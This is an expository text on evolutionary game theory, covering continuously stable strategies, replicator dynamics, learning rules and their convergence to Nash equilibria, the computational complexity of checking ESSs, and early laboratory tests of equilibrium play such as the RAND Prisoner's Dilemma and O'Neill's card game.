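Body size, the share of sons in a litter and the price of a product can all change by small steps. In 1983 Ilan Eshel showed that resisting mutants is then not enough. Cressman and Apaloo illustrate the problem with the payoff

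u(x, y) = ax² + bxy,

where x and y are numbers in an interval around 0. If everyone plays 0, a mutant gets ax², so 0 is a strict equilibrium exactly when a is negative.

Now let a = −1 and b = 3, and suppose the whole population has moved to 1. Residents get 2. A mutant at 1.1 gets 2.09 and one at 0.9 gets 1.89, so each successful mutation takes the population further from 0. No mutant can invade a population at 0, but a population that starts anywhere else will never reach 0 by small steps.

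A strategy is convergence stable if small successful mutations move a nearby population towards it, which here requires 2a + b to be negative. Eshel's continuously stable strategy is a strict equilibrium that is also convergence stable. Under a third test, a few animals playing 0 must be able to invade a population that plays something close to 0, which requires a + b to be negative.

| a, b | Strict equilibrium at 0 | Small steps lead to 0 | Rare 0-players invade nearby populations |
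|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| −2, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, −3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, evolution by small steps leads the population to 0, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Once everyone plays 0, a mutant playing any other strategy x gets x² and does better. The population then splits in two, and if the strategies run from −1 to 1, it ends with half the animals at each extreme. Biologists call this evolutionary branching and have used it to model how one species might become two.

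For mixed strategies over finitely many pure ones, all three tests agree with the ordinary ESS conditions, so the distinction was easy to miss. Iqbal and Abbott (2026), in *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein quantum game*, note that with infinitely many strategies, an ESS is also no longer guaranteed to have a single invasion barrier that works against every mutant.

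### Several genes

Biologists worried most about the assumption that offspring copy their parents. R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem had suggested that selection raises a population's average fitness to a maximum. In the 1960s P. A. P. Moran found examples with two genes in which average fitness falls all the way to equilibrium, and Samuel Karlin later showed that these were not isolated exceptions. Reproduction reshuffles the two genes, so a fit parent's favourable combination breaks up and its offspring may be no fitter than anyone else's. If selection can fail to produce the best behaviour even in these examples, where animals don't affect one another, there is little reason to expect it to produce a Nash equilibrium in a game.

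Selten and Hammerstein say in the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues that few field biologists were disturbed, because they saw too much evidence of adaptation. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman made progress by asking whether Moran's kind of equilibrium would survive new mutations as well as reshuffling. They found that, near an ESS, a mutation that upsets such an equilibrium tends at first to move the population towards the ESS.

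Hammerstein and Selten built on this work with their streetcar theorem, under which behaviour at the terminal stop must be a Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover how long the process takes to get there, and it holds only if the process converges. Their matching result for ESSs covers only populations in which all the animals behave alike, but animals of one species often behave differently. They therefore thought that Nash equilibrium was more widely significant in nature than the ESS, although biologists had developed the ESS themselves.

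### Repeated games

Two animals that use the same pure strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always produce the same sequence of moves. A mutant that differs from the residents only in how it would respond to some other sequence behaves just like a resident, both against residents and against other mutants. All four payoffs are equal, as they are between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperators, so the second ESS condition fails. The same argument applies to every pure strategy, so the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no pure ESS.

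Iqbal and Abbott point out that if two strategies get identical payoffs against every opponent, neither can be an ESS, and that treating the two as one can restore stability. This doesn't work for tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, because they get different payoffs against some other strategies. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum gave the example of a tit-for-tat population that contains a few animals playing tit-for-two-tats. The two types behave identically until a third appears, one that plays tit-for-tat but opens with a defection. Tit-for-tat falls into alternating retaliation with this third type, while tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection. If each round leads to another with probability 0.9, tit-for-tat expects a total payoff of 14.2 against the third type and tit-for-two-tats expects 18. As long as mutation keeps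 supplying the third type, tit-for-two-tats gains on tit-for-tat.

Selten dealt with unreached situations as he had for rational players, by assuming that every animal makes occasional mistakes, so that every sequence of moves sometimes occurs. In 1983 he defined a limit ESS as a limit of ESSs of such games as the mistakes become rare.

### Checking and computing an ESS

A computer can check a Nash equilibrium by trying each pure deviation. An ESS must also resist mixed mutants that tie with it, and there are infinitely many of those. A successful mutant is easy to verify once found, but showing that none exists can require a very long search. Checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is coNP-complete, so a fast general method would also give a fast method for every problem whose "no" answers are easy to verify.

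Avramopoulos (2015) proved in *On the computational complexity of evolution* that this holds even in partnership games, where both players always get the same payoff. An ESS of such a game is a local peak of the average payoff, so recognising one means recognising a local peak of a quadratic function. This is hard because there are too many directions to check when there are many strategies.

Deciding whether a game has any ESS is harder still. *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Conitzer, 2018) proves that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, after Kousha Etessami and Andreas Lochbihler had narrowed down its complexity. *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide* (Melissourgos and Spirakis, 2017) shows that the problem stays coNP-hard even when payoffs can vary anywhere within certain intervals, so the hardness does not depend on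 finely tuned payoffs. The paper also cites a result that large games with random, independent payoffs almost surely have an ESS.

Group interactions make evolutionary stability harder to check, while roles make it easier. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, showed that with three or more players, checking whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether a polynomial condition holds for all real numbers. With two roles, Selten's theorem makes the check easy, because a computer can search the cells of the payoff table for strict equilibria.

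Finding an ESS is hard in general but can be manageable in small games. For each possible support, Ganzfried's 2025 algorithm for three or more players finds a symmetric equilibrium, tests it against mutants, and then searches the same support for another equilibrium, a step that two-player methods don't need. He ran it on 600 random three-player games with three to eight strategies, and all but 20 had an ESS. With eight strategies, a full search took 15 seconds on average on a laptop, and finding the first ESS took 0.7 seconds. Of the 1,482 equilibria found in the eight-strategy games, 258 were ESSs. Most of the others were easy to rule out because a pure mutant could invade.

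Games with hidden information need a different method because a strategy must specify an action for every possible signal. An animal with five possible signals and six possible actions has 7,776 pure strategies, and the number of supports is too large to check one by one. Ganzfried (2025), in *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games*, instead works with the probability of each action after each signal. His main example is two cancer cell lines under a therapy that is equally likely to be weak or strong. Each line gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and then proliferates, becomes resistant or goes dormant.

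The algorithm found seven symmetric equilibria in 0.3 seconds. In all of them, cells proliferate after a signal that the therapy is weak. They differ in how cells respond to the other signal, and only the three in which cells always respond to it the same way are ESSs. Selten's theorem does not explain this, since both lines can get the same signal. In each of the four mixed equilibria, some mutant does as well against the residents as they do against each other, and does better against itself than the residents do against it.

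ESSs were rarer in larger random games of this type than in the three-player games. In games with five signals and six actions, the algorithm found an average of 11.6 symmetric equilibria per game, but only 11 of the 25 games had an ESS. Both programs use numerical tolerances and do not test mutants that are very close to the resident strategy, so their results are not proofs.

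## Whether play returns to equilibrium after a disturbance

The deviation inequality compares payoffs at a single profile and does not describe how play changes over time. It can show that nobody has a reason to leave an equilibrium, but not that play will return after a disturbance. Whether play returns depends on how people or animals change their behaviour when payoffs change.

### Populations that learn from experience

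The mass-action interpretation in Nash's thesis describes such a process. Nash imagined a large population for each position in a game, such as one of owners and one of intruders. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each population plays the game. The participants do not need "full knowledge of the total structure of the game" or skill at reasoning, but they gather evidence about the payoff of each of their pure strategies.

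Nash also assumed that the average frequency of each pure strategy is stable. These frequencies form a population state, which is mathematically the same as a mixed strategy. Because participants are drawn independently at random, each pure strategy earns on average what it would earn against the corresponding mixed strategies. Participants who have learned these averages use only the pure strategies with the highest average payoff. By the indifference rule, the frequencies then form a Nash equilibrium.

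In Nash's mass-action interpretation, players don't need to know each other's payoffs or beliefs, and an equilibrium can be mixed without any individual randomising. But Nash assumed that the frequency of each strategy was stable. While people are still learning, these frequencies change, and so do the payoffs they are learning about. In the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, Weibull suggested modelling how large populations gradually adapt to see where they settle.

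### The replicator equation

The best-known model of this kind is the one that Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. Suppose that each animal has offspring at a rate equal to its payoff, and that the offspring use the same pure strategy as their parent. Let x_i be the share of the population that uses strategy i. The number of animals using i grows at the rate u(i, x), and the whole population grows at the average rate u(x, x). The share of i therefore grows at the difference between these two rates:

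dx_i/dt = x_i [u(i, x) − u(x, x)].

Under the replicator equation, a strategy becomes more common if its payoff is above the population average and less common if it is below. Taylor and Jonker noted that people who switch to successful strategies would have a similar effect. Mailath's *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (1998) describes several economic models of learning that lead to the same equation. The people in these models are naive, because they respond to current payoffs without considering that everyone else is adjusting too. Mailath thinks this is reasonable in a large population but not in a small group, whose members would notice their effect on one another.

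In Hawk–Dove, let x be the share of hawks. Hawk yields 2 − 3x and dove yields 1 − x, so hawk yields 1 − 2x more. With two strategies, the replicator equation multiplies this difference by the two shares:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The share of hawks, x, rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. Any population that contains both types converges to x = ½, and close to that point the distance from it halves about every 1.4 units of time. Mailath's example of traders who bargain boldly or cautiously has payoffs that give exactly the same equation. Two bold traders never reach an agreement, so boldness does better than caution only while it is fairly rare.

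Now suppose that owners and intruders form separate populations, with hawk shares p and q. Each animal meets only members of the other population, so

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p).

The state p = q = ½ is still a Nash equilibrium, and neither share changes there. But suppose a disturbance moves p to 0.51 and q to 0.49. Owners now meet slightly fewer hawks, so fighting becomes the better choice for them and p rises. Intruders meet slightly more hawks, so backing off becomes the better choice for them and q falls. Each change reinforces the other until all owners are hawks and all intruders are doves, which is the Bourgeois convention.

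If p and q both start at 0.51, they both return to ½, but any difference between them grows. Such a point is called a saddle because it attracts from some directions and repels in others. Both models have the same payoffs and equilibrium strategies, but in a single population, an increase in hawks makes hawk less attractive to that same population, whereas an increase in hawks among owners makes it less attractive only to intruders.

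### The folk theorem

A rest point is a state at which no share changes. A state is Lyapunov stable if play that starts close enough to it stays close to it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, play returns to it after any small enough disturbance. For one population that plays a symmetric game under the replicator dynamics, Hofbauer and Sigmund list four results, which researchers call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

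1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
3. If a path starts with every strategy present and converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

The first result follows from the indifference rule. All strategies in use at an equilibrium yield the same payoff, so none can grow at the expense of another. The fourth holds because a strategy that is the only best reply to itself still pays more than every other strategy when a few individuals play something else, so its share grows back to 1.

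The second and third results have a common proof. If a state z is not a Nash equilibrium, some pure strategy i pays more than the average there. Since payoffs change smoothly, i also pays more than the average by at least some fixed amount at every state near z. While the population stays near z, the share of i grows exponentially. Even a tiny initial share of i eventually moves the population away from z, so z is not Lyapunov stable. A path with i present cannot converge to z either, because the share of i would then have to grow without limit.

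Some rest points are not Nash equilibria. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating, the share x of defectors follows dx/dt = x(1 − x). A population of cooperators (x = 0) is at rest because there are no defectors to reproduce or to copy. But if one individual in a thousand defects, half the population will defect after about 7 units of time.

Some Nash equilibria are not stable. In the Stag Hunt, if x is the share of stag hunters, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(8x − 7). The mixed equilibrium at x = 7/8 is a rest point, but a population slightly above it moves to all stag and one slightly below it moves to all hare. Both pure equilibria are strict and therefore asymptotically stable. If every starting share were equally likely, seven populations in eight would end up hunting hares.

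An unstable equilibrium may take a long time to break down. In Example 6 of Nash's 1951 paper, players get 1 if both choose a and 0 otherwise. The share x of a-players follows dx/dt = x²(1 − x), so the equilibrium in which everyone plays b is unstable. But a-players who start at 1% of the population take about 103 units of time to reach half, because at first they rarely meet one another. Defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma take fewer than 5 units to grow from 1% to half.

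Weibull's contribution to the seminar extends the second and third results beyond the replicator equation to any imitation process in which, whenever some strategies have above-average payoffs, at least one of them spreads if anyone is using it. Weibull also considered people who can try strategies that nobody is using. If they tend to move towards strategies with above-average payoffs, every rest point is a Nash equilibrium, so universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer a rest point.

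The folk theorem leads to a proof that equilibria exist. Hofbauer and Sigmund add a small constant flow of immigrants, split equally among the pure strategies. No strategy's share can then fall to zero, and a version of Brouwer's theorem guarantees a rest point at which every strategy is present. As the flow shrinks to zero, these rest points have at least one limit, and every such limit is a Nash equilibrium.

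Lyapunov stability does not rule out equilibria that depend on empty threats. Mailath discusses a simple bargaining game, and the payoffs of Weibull's bargaining example illustrate it well if both sides care only about money. Proposers offer responders either half of a sum of 10, which responders must accept, or a tenth of it, which they may refuse. Let p be the share of proposers who offer half and q the share of responders who would refuse a tenth. Then

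dp/dt = p(1 − p)(9q − 4) and dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(1 − p).

Suppose that in an ultimatum game where proposers offer either half or a tenth, a share p = 0.95 of proposers offer half and a share q = 0.8 of responders would refuse a tenth. Offering a tenth earns less than offering half, so the proposers who do it soon disappear. Until then, refusing lowers responders' payoffs, so q falls slightly below 0.8. Once nobody offers a tenth, responders can't learn that accepting it would pay, and q stops falling. Every state with p = 1 and q above 4/9 is Lyapunov stable, although the threat to refuse fails Selten's test of subgame perfection.

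None of these states is asymptotically stable. Each time a few small offers reappear, q falls slightly. Once q is below 4/9, small offers earn proposers more than equal splits do, and the population can move to the state where proposers offer a tenth and responders accept it. But Mailath cautions against calling the equal split fragile, because small changes in behaviour that the model omits may also matter. He concludes that evolutionary models give backward induction little support.

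### Why a population returns to an ESS

An evolutionarily stable strategy is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics. Taylor and Jonker proved this under an extra condition that nearly all ESSs meet, and Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, proved it without the condition. The proof uses a function that rises along every path near the ESS. If e is the ESS and x is the population state, let

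V(x) = Π_i x_i^(e_i),

which is the product of the shares, each raised to the power of its probability in e. In Hawk–Dove, where e is half hawk, V is the square root of x(1 − x). V has its maximum at e and nowhere else, because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean.

The growth rate of a product of powers is the weighted sum of the growth rates of its factors. Under the replicator dynamics, the growth rate of V is therefore

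Σ_i e_i [u(i, x) − u(x, x)] = u(e, x) − u(x, x).

By the one-inequality definition of an ESS, the right side is positive at every state close to e other than e itself. V is like the height of a hill with e at the summit. A population that starts near the summit can only climb, so it stays near e and converges to it. Such a function is called a Lyapunov function.

If an ESS uses every pure strategy, the inequality holds at all other states. The population then returns to the ESS after any disturbance that leaves some users of every strategy, and the game has no other asymptotically stable state.

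The converse is not true, as Zeeman showed with a game of three strategies, in which the row strategy gets these payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium can be asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics without being an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Consider a symmetric game with three strategies, whose payoffs against strategies 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 6, −4) for strategy 1, (−3, 0, 5) for strategy 2 and (−1, 3, 0) for strategy 3. If a third of the population uses each strategy, every strategy yields 2/3, so the equal mixture is a Nash equilibrium. It is not an ESS, because mutants that play strategy 1 also get 2/3 against the equal mixture, and they get 0 against one another, while the equal mixture gets −4/3 against them. Under the replicator dynamics, the population still returns to the equal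 mixture after a small enough disturbance.

Suppose strategy 1 becomes slightly more common. This hurts strategy 2 the most, so strategy 2 becomes rarer. But strategy 1 earned its highest payoff against strategy 2, and it does badly against strategy 3, which is now more common. Strategy 1 therefore loses its advantage, and strategy 2, which does well against strategy 3, recovers. The population spirals back towards equilibrium, and one full turn reduces a small disturbance to about 1% of its original size.

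The equal mixture recovers only from fairly small disturbances. Strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium, so a population in which nearly everyone plays it will stay there. Both states of Zeeman's game are therefore asymptotically stable, but only strategy 1 is an ESS.

A state that is asymptotically stable but not an ESS is vulnerable to mutants that cooperate. Taylor and Jonker point out that a group of mutants could keep its advantage and spread if its successful members shared their gains so that the group's composition stayed the same. An ESS is also safe against this kind of cooperation. Mailath adds that if offspring can inherit mixed strategies, the ESSs and the asymptotically stable states are the same.

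The proof also assumes that the population changes continuously. Taylor and Jonker considered species with separate generations, in which an animal with payoff r leaves r + 1 offspring. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with a payoff of −0.1 for a draw, the equal mixture is an ESS, and the continuous process leads back to it. But with separate generations, each generation responds to the one before it and overshoots, so a small disturbance grows by about 14% per generation.

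### Populations that circle

In ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors, the average payoff is always 0. If r, p and s are the shares of the three moves, the replicator equation gives

dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s) and ds/dt = s(p − r).

The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product rps never changes. If half the population initially plays rock and a quarter plays each of the other moves, the product stays at 1/32. Paper then becomes more common, followed by scissors and then rock again, and the population follows the same closed curve forever. Each share swings between about 19% and 50%.

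The equal mixture is therefore Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. It still correctly describes average behaviour. Over a full cycle each share returns to its starting value, so its average growth rate is zero. The average shares of scissors and paper are then equal, as are those of the other pairs, so each move has an average share of one third.

A small payoff d for a draw changes this. If d is negative, the equal mixture is an ESS and the population spirals in towards it. If d is positive, the product rps shrinks towards zero. The population cycles from nearly all rock to nearly all paper to nearly all scissors, getting closer to each extreme and staying near it longer each time. The game's only symmetric equilibrium then does not describe where the population goes. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that even the time averages need not converge.

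Taylor and Jonker thought that a game with three strategies could have a limit cycle, which is an isolated closed curve that nearby paths approach. Zeeman corrected this, and Hofbauer and Sigmund report a general proof that limit cycles need at least four strategies. With four, simulations also show chaotic behaviour.

Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, extend the idea of an ESS to such cycles. They compare the average payoffs of residents and mutants over a whole cycle and prove that a cycle that passes their test attracts all nearby paths. They also show a limit cycle that fails the test, so the test is sufficient but not necessary. As examples of real populations that oscillate, they cite two forms of a cichlid fish and three strains of *E. coli*. On any limit cycle that uses every strategy, the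 average state is a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason as in Rock–Paper–Scissors, although the population may never be in that state.

### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

The saddle in Hawk–Dove illustrates a general problem with mixed equilibria when each role has its own population. An owner's payoffs depend on the intruders' mixture, not on the other owners' mixture, so near a mixed equilibrium a small change in the owners' mixture has almost no effect on how fast that mixture changes. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink must therefore add up to zero. In Hawk–Dove they are ½ and −½, so disturbances shrink in one direction but grow in another.

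The only other possibility is that small disturbances neither grow nor shrink at first, as in Sugden's version of Matching Pennies. If the row population shows heads with frequency p and the column population with frequency q, the replicator equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 3p).

The quantity p(1 − p)²q(1 − q)² stays constant, so after a disturbance the two populations circle around the game's only equilibrium, p = q = 1/3, without returning to it.

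According to *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012), a state is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics for several populations if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. This matches Selten's theorem that only strict equilibria can be evolutionarily stable when animals have distinct roles. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, report that the same is true of several other classes of learning rule. Many games have no strict equilibrium, and in those games these rules have no asymptotically stable state.

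In 2003 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell considered all learning rules they called uncoupled, in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Nearly every simple model of learning is uncoupled, since people usually know much less about others' aims than about their own. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) describes how Hart and Mas-Colell constructed a game with a single mixed equilibrium that no such rule leads to. Their theorem covers rules that respond only to the current state and requires convergence to survive small disturbances.

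Jason Milionis and co-authors published a proof in 2023 that in some games, every adjustment rule has a starting point from which play never reaches a Nash equilibrium. The result holds regardless of what players know.

These results matter for markets in which software sets prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point out in *Agentic Markets* that a seller's pricing algorithm typically observes only the profit from the price it has just charged, and cannot compute an equilibrium because it has no information on its rivals' costs. Play between such algorithms may converge, cycle or become chaotic. Bichler and colleagues note that learning converges in some classes of game, including potential games and games in which a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others.

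A weaker guarantee holds in all games. An algorithm has no regret if, in the long run, its average payoff is at least as high as it would have been from always using the best single action. If all players use such algorithms, the distribution of their past play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are like Aumann's correlated equilibria, except that players must decide whether to follow the chance device before they hear its recommendation. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a much looser prediction than Nash equilibrium, and may include dominated strategies.

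### Mixed equilibria under weaker conditions

So and Ma ask which mixed equilibria players can learn when the equilibria are not asymptotically stable. They define uniform stability, which requires that play near an equilibrium does not move away under any of a broad family of learning rules.

They find that uniform stability is connected to whether the players could gain by moving together. Suppose the players start from a mixed equilibrium, and the first player raises the probability of their first strategy by a while the second raises theirs by b. The strategic part of a player's payoff is their gain from moving, compared with keeping their equilibrium strategy while the other player moves. In three of the games, with separate populations for the two roles, these gains are as follows.

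| Game | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Replicator dynamics near the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk–Dove | −2ab | −2ab | Saddle |
| Stag Hunt | 8ab | 8ab | Saddle |
| Sugden's Matching Pennies | 3ab | −3ab | Circles |

In Hawk–Dove, both players gain if one fights more often and the other less often. In the Stag Hunt, both gain if they move in the same direction. In Matching Pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no joint move helps both. So and Ma prove in general that if play at and around a fully mixed equilibrium is uniformly stable, no small joint move can raise the strategic part of every player's payoff.

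The result of So and Ma covers only the strategic part of the payoffs, which is the part that guides learning. Suppose that each player in Matching Pennies also gets 10 whenever the other shows heads. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so the equilibrium and the learning process stay the same, and the players circle round an equilibrium that gives each of them 4 on average. If both always showed heads, they would get 12 and 10. The result therefore shows only that players at a stable mixed equilibrium cannot all gain in the strategic part of their payoffs, and the equilibrium may still be bad for them overall.

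So and Ma also show that players can reach such equilibria. In their model, each player repeatedly moves a small step towards a smoothed best reply, which gives better strategies more probability without putting all of it on the best one. For any amount of smoothing, play converges if it starts close enough and the steps are small enough. Reducing the smoothing brings the point where play settles as close to the equilibrium as desired. The error after T steps is proportional to 1/√T, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as many steps. Players approach strict equilibria faster.

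Toonsi and Shamma instead give players some memory. Suppose each population in Sugden's game uses the current trend in its own payoffs to forecast the other's behaviour a short time ahead, and responds to that forecast. Play then spirals inward to the mixed equilibrium instead of circling it. Toonsi and Shamma cite earlier research that used such forecasts to reach the equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's own example. The forecasts require no knowledge of anyone else's payoffs, so the impossibility result depended on players lacking memory as well as that knowledge.

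Toonsi and Shamma prove that for every fully mixed equilibrium that meets a mild regularity condition, there is an uncoupled rule with memory that leads play to it from nearby. But they also construct pairs of games in which any rule that is stable at the mixed equilibrium of one is unstable at that of the other, so the rule has to suit the game. Players who do not know one another's payoffs may not know which of the two games they are in, and so cannot be sure of choosing the right rule.

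Some of these rules are also implausible as models of people. Toonsi and Shamma propose that a natural rule should at least learn a best reply when the payoffs settle to constant values. They relate this property to whether the player's memory is stable without feedback from the game, and show that players can learn some mixed equilibria only if their memory is unstable in this sense.

### Learnable equilibria and the index

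Another approach is to ask whether an equilibrium is stable under at least one reasonable rule. Du uses a definition that Josef Hofbauer proposed in 2003 for one population that plays a symmetric game. An equilibrium is learnable if it is asymptotically stable under some myopic adjustment rule. Such a rule is continuous, never moves the population in a direction that lowers its average payoff against the current state, and has every Nash equilibrium as a rest point. The replicator dynamics is one such rule, and every ESS is asymptotically stable under it, so every ESS is learnable.

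Du shows that a simple calculation is enough to identify the learnable equilibria of generic games, which are games without coincidences that a tiny change in the payoffs would remove. First add a constant to all the payoffs so that they are positive, which does not affect the equilibria. If an equilibrium x uses k pure strategies, and A_x is the table of payoffs among those strategies alone, the index of x is

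index(x) = (−1)^(k−1) × sign(det A_x),

where det is the determinant. In a generic game the index is always +1 or −1, and the indices of all the equilibria add up to +1.

In Du's coordination game, where matching pays 2 and not matching pays 1, the pure equilibria have k = 1 and a determinant of 2, so their index is +1. The half-and-half mixture has k = 2 and a determinant of 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so its index is −1. By the same calculation, the mixed equilibrium has an index of −1 in the Stag Hunt and +1 in Hawk–Dove.

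Hofbauer stated that in generic two-player games, an equilibrium is learnable if and only if its index is +1, but he never published a proof. Stefano Demichelis and Klaus Ritzberger had proved that every learnable equilibrium of a generic game has index +1. Du proved the converse for symmetric games in June 2026. Since the indices of a game's equilibria add up to +1, every generic symmetric game has at least one learnable equilibrium, though it may have no ESS. Requiring index +1 also rules out nearly half of the equilibria in games with many of them. Tests such as perfect and proper equilibrium rule out none in generic games of this kind.

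The requirement is weak. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with a small positive payoff for draws, the equal mixture has index +1, but the replicator dynamics moves away from it. Du's proof constructs a rule that can lead the population back. At each state, the rule combines a move in the direction that raises the average payoff fastest with a sideways move that leaves the payoff unchanged. The combined move still raises the payoff, and if the sideways part is large enough and points the right way, the population spirals inwards. A population would have to follow a rule of this kind to reach the equilibrium, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect that it would.

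The condition that the game be generic is necessary. In a coordination game with three strategies, where players again get 2 for matching and 1 otherwise, the equal mixture of all three has index +1 but is not learnable. This is a potential game, and the potential never falls under any myopic adjustment rule. Every other state near the equal mixture has a higher potential than the mixture, so a population that leaves it cannot return. Du's theorem implies that arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs would make a nearby mixture learnable.

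## Experiments and field data on equilibrium and its stability

Du's theorem guarantees that some rule of adjustment leads to each learnable equilibrium, but only observation can show which rules people follow. Researchers have tested whether people's choices satisfy the deviation inequality and, separately, whether play moves towards equilibria that are stable under some model of adjustment and away from the rest. A population that circles an equilibrium can match it closely on average even though, at almost every moment, some members would gain by switching.

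### The first tests at RAND

In January 1950, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had two people play a game against each other 100 times, with payoffs in cents. It was the first Prisoner's Dilemma, although it did not yet have that name.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Row defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

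In every Nash equilibrium of the 100-round game, both players defect in every round, so Row earns nothing and Column earns 50 cents. If both always cooperated, Row would earn 50 cents and Column a dollar. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that Row actually earned 40 cents and Column 65 cents. Both players cooperated in 60 rounds, and both defected in only 14. According to a story by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), one of the players was the economist Armen Alchian, who was slow to return the other's cooperation.

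Dresher and Flood concluded that people do not tend to choose equilibrium strategies and are more likely to split the difference. Nash disagreed in a comment that they printed in their report. He argued that the experiment amounted to "one large multimove game", in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. If each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, as with tit-for-tat. This adds only half a cent for Row and one cent for Column, so the pair of strategies is very nearly an equilibrium. The pair would be an exact equilibrium if there were no fixed last round and each round led to another with a probability of at least 2/3.

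Nash thought that 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason back from the end, so he expected cooperation with some aggression in the last rounds. He was surprised by how inefficiently the players had collected the rewards. He suggested changing opponents and hiding all results until the end, which would remove the interaction between rounds. Without that change, the experiment provides little evidence about the deviation inequality for a single round, and it had only two subjects. Dresher and Flood did not change their interpretation. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) also concluded from one of his experiments that people tend to start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one.

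In 1952, Nash ran an experiment with Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering in which small groups played several games for money. Players bargained by making, accepting or declining bids without knowing who their opponents were. The results gave mixed support to the theories they tested. The experimenters advised against keeping the same people together, because a series of plays turns into one complicated game, and against symmetric games, because players often simply agreed on equal shares. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, which says that Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social behaviour. Milnor later wrote that the assumption that players are rational and know one another's aims "is seldom completely true".

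Equal shares need not be a sign of failure, since in many games they are one of several equilibria. In 1957 the economist Thomas Schelling asked people how they would play Nash's bargaining game for $100 with a partner they could not talk to, and 36 of 40 claimed $50. In another of his questions, three people called A, B and C each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three orders matched, the person named first would get $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Of the 40 people asked, 33 chose alphabetical order, including 14 of the 16 Cs, who would get the smallest prize from it.

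Writing ABC was the best choice for each C. Given the As' and Bs' choices, a C who wrote ABC had about a 62% chance of winning $1, and any other order had almost no chance of matching. Fairness cannot explain the choice of ABC, so Schelling thought that people look for the most prominent equilibrium. His questions were hypothetical, and he called his respondents an unscientific sample.

### The indifference rule in the laboratory

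A mixed equilibrium is a harder test because every strategy in use must earn the same expected payoff. In a repeated zero-sum game, equilibrium also requires each choice to be independent of earlier ones, since an opponent could exploit any pattern.

Barry O'Neill designed a game for this purpose in 1987. Each player picks one of four cards, an ace, a two, a three or a joker. Player A wins if both pick the joker or if they pick two different number cards, counting the ace as a number card. Player B wins otherwise. There are only two results, so a player's attitude to risk makes no difference. If B picks the joker with probability j and the other three cards equally often, A wins with probability j by picking the joker and 2(1 − j)/3 by picking any other card. These probabilities are equal at j = 0.4. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the joker 40% of the time and each other card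 20% of the time, and A wins 40% of the rounds.

O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each. Their total frequencies came close to the equilibrium frequencies, and he took this as support for the theory. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed the data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found much less support. ("Minimax" refers to von Neumann's solution, which coincides with Nash equilibrium here.) Many players' choices depended on their own earlier choices, and several players' choices also depended on their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal saw no sign that players came closer to equilibrium with experience.

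Pooled data can hide such failures, because one person's excess of jokers cancels another's shortage. Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, ran O'Neill's game at the University of Tokyo with 18 pairs of individuals and 18 pairs of two-person teams, and analysed 132 rounds per pair. The individuals' pooled choices fit the equilibrium slightly better than the teams' did. But individuals differed more from one another than teams did, and their chance of winning depended on which card they picked. Individuals in B's position often lost with the joker several times in a row. Teams won about equally often with every card, although both teams' and individuals' choices still depended on their earlier ones.

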